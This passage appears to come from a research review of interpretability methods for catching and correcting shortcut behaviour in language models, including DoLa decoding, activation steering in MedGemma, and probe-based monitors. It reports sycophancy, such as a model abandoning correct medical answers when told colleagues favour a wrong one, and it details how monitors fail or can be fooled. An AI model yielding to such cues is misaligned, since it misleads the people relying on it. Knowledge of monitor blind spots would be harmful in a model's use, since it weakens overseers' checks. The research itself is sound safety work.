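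Stopping early probably does much more harm in newer models. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to confident answers to factual questions. In roughly the first 80% of the layers, the leading token matched the final one less than 25% of the time, and it settled only after a relative depth of 0.85. The lens can be inaccurate in middle layers, but early exit has the same problem because it uses the same readings. Confident errors and confident correct answers also followed similar curves, which gives a monitor no basis for deciding when to stop early.

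### Contrasting late layers with early ones

DoLa, a method that Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, trusts the late layers instead. It assumes that factual knowledge enters there, so it favours tokens whose probability has grown since an earlier layer. As *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, DoLa picks the early layer afresh for each token, choosing the one whose predictions differ most from the final ones. It then ranks the tokens that the final layer considers plausible by a score such as

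$$F(x) = \log\frac{q_{\text{final}}(x)}{q_{\text{early}}(x)},$$

where $q$ is a token's probability at that layer. For example, suppose that the final layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4, while the early layer gives them 0.3 and 0.1. The ratios are 1.7 and 4, so DoLa chooses "Canberra".

DoLa helps if the early layers favour a common but wrong association. If a shortcut takes effect late, DoLa will amplify it. For example, when GPT-J is given examples with wrong labels, DoLa would favour the label that gains support in the late layers, which is often the wrong one. DoLa can also reject a correct answer that the early layers already favoured, even though the late layers still favour it.

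Later tests of DoLa found mixed results. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On questions that invite misconceptions, the share of truthful answers fell from 88.9% to 79.1%, while the share of informative ones rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. Accuracy rose by one point on grade-school mathematics and fell by two on questions that require several facts.

Yu and colleagues found that the early-layer predictions DoLa divides by were nearly uniform over the vocabulary, so dividing by them often barely changed the ranking of tokens. Their own method uses a copy of the model with a few layers removed as the weaker predictor, and it raised truthfulness to 92.8%. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) also reports inconsistent results for DoLa, sometimes worse than ordinary decoding. Huang and colleagues compared five corrections,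 including DoLa, and none removed more than 8.3% of confident errors while preserving at least 97% of correct answers.

### Steering by type of medical case

In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) applied steering to MedGemma-27B, a medical model with 62 layers. They gave it 1,273 medical licensing exam questions, each with and without a statement that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. With the statement, the model switched from the correct answer to the suggested one on 135 questions.

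For these cases, the researchers subtracted the average state without the misleading statement from the average state with it. They then removed a multiple of this difference from the model's states, one layer at a time. This steering had almost no effect before layer 20. It worked best at layer 29 (relative depth 0.47), where it corrected 21.9% of the changed answers. When the prompt contained no misleading statement, the steered model kept 91.2% of its correct answers.

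Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz adapted the steering to the type of case by grouping the individual differences into two clusters and using a separate direction for each. The clusters differed slightly in average sentence length (13.8 and 13.0 words), which they interpret as a difference between complex and more direct cases. The best correction rate rose to 29.2%, but only 73.0% of the correct answers stayed correct. On a set of this size, that means about 10 more errors corrected and 25 more correct answers lost. They consider this loss a barrier to clinical use.

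These figures imply that steering every prompt would usually lower accuracy. Steering in one direction would raise accuracy only if the statement misled the model on more than about 29% of questions, or about 48% with two directions. The actual share was 10.6%. These thresholds assume that the model answers all the other questions correctly without steering and that steering loses those answers at the same rates.

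The correction rates may also be too optimistic, because the paper describes no separate test cases. The clusters also depend on the difference between a case's states with and without the statement. A deployed system that could remove the statement and rerun the prompt could just use the second answer.

Switching off attention heads is more selective, but it also has drawbacks. Removing one of Llama's opinion heads lowered accuracy on plain prompts by up to 6 points, and would probably also make a user's correct opinion less helpful. Removing the heads that copy labels would leave a model unable to follow arbitrary labels. A monitor could limit both drawbacks by switching the heads off only when it detects the shortcut.

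### How a monitor can fail

The cue may take a form missing from the monitor's training examples. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on problems with an irrelevant quantity, such as a temperature, and tested it on problems where the distractor had the same units as the answer. Its AUROC was 0.451. Training on the second kind and testing on the first gave 0.511, so neither probe did better than guessing. A frozen probe reached 0.820 on 15 new problem families, but only 0.667 and 0.688 when the two kinds of problem in those families were scored separately. The pooled figure was higher because the probe could partly succeed by telling the two kinds apart.

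A monitor for sycophancy could fail in the same way. Llama uses partly different attention heads when a user states an opinion and when the user only expresses doubt, so a monitor trained on one case may miss the other.

A probe may also be detecting something that accompanies the shortcut, such as difficulty or a style of writing. Mishra and colleagues' probe gave one circuit problem a sensitivity score of 0.966, although the irrelevant detail had not lowered the correct answer's probability at all. In written reasoning, the state may indicate which answer the model is about to mention rather than which it will choose. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested this by swapping whole states at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B. The swap had a large effect on which answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap.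 A monitor could therefore raise an alarm when the model is only about to discuss the user's suggestion, perhaps to reject it.

Similarly, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed features that a probe relied on but the model's decision did not. This changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. A correction aimed at such features would look successful on the monitor but leave the shortcut in place.

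Further training can also make a monitor out of date. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of how models process syntax, found that the effect of patching across layers differed systematically between base and instruction-tuned models. After each update, developers would need to retest the monitor on conflict inputs and measure its false-alarm rate on ordinary ones.

### Cheaper signals from the output

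A monitor that reads internal states should do better than one that needs only the prompt or the output. In the physics problems, the fitted entropy classifier matched the probe. Other signals that don't use internal states were weaker. Comparing the answers to two versions of a problem gave an AUROC of 0.668, a classifier applied to the model's written reasoning gave 0.599, and another language model used as a judge gave 0.480. Adding internal states to a combination of nine such signals raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for the gain just included zero.

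For sycophantic anchors, the result depended on the model. With a lower importance threshold of 0.2, the probe beat a word-frequency classifier by 15 points in the Llama-based model (91.9% against 76.7%). The two were about equal in Qwen-7B, and the word-frequency classifier was 9 points better in Falcon.

Output uncertainty is a poor way to detect errors that a model makes confidently. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. Huang and colleagues found that it separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 after instruction tuning. For 68.4% of the tuned models' confident errors, resampling kept producing the same wrong answer. Internal monitors could be most useful for such errors, but testing this would require comparing them with output-based monitors on the same confident errors.

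If the suspected cue is a known sentence, the best check may be to run the model again without it. If the answer changes, the sentence mattered, whichever layers carried its influence. The second run doubles the computation for a short answer, and the check does not work when the sentence also contains information the model needs.
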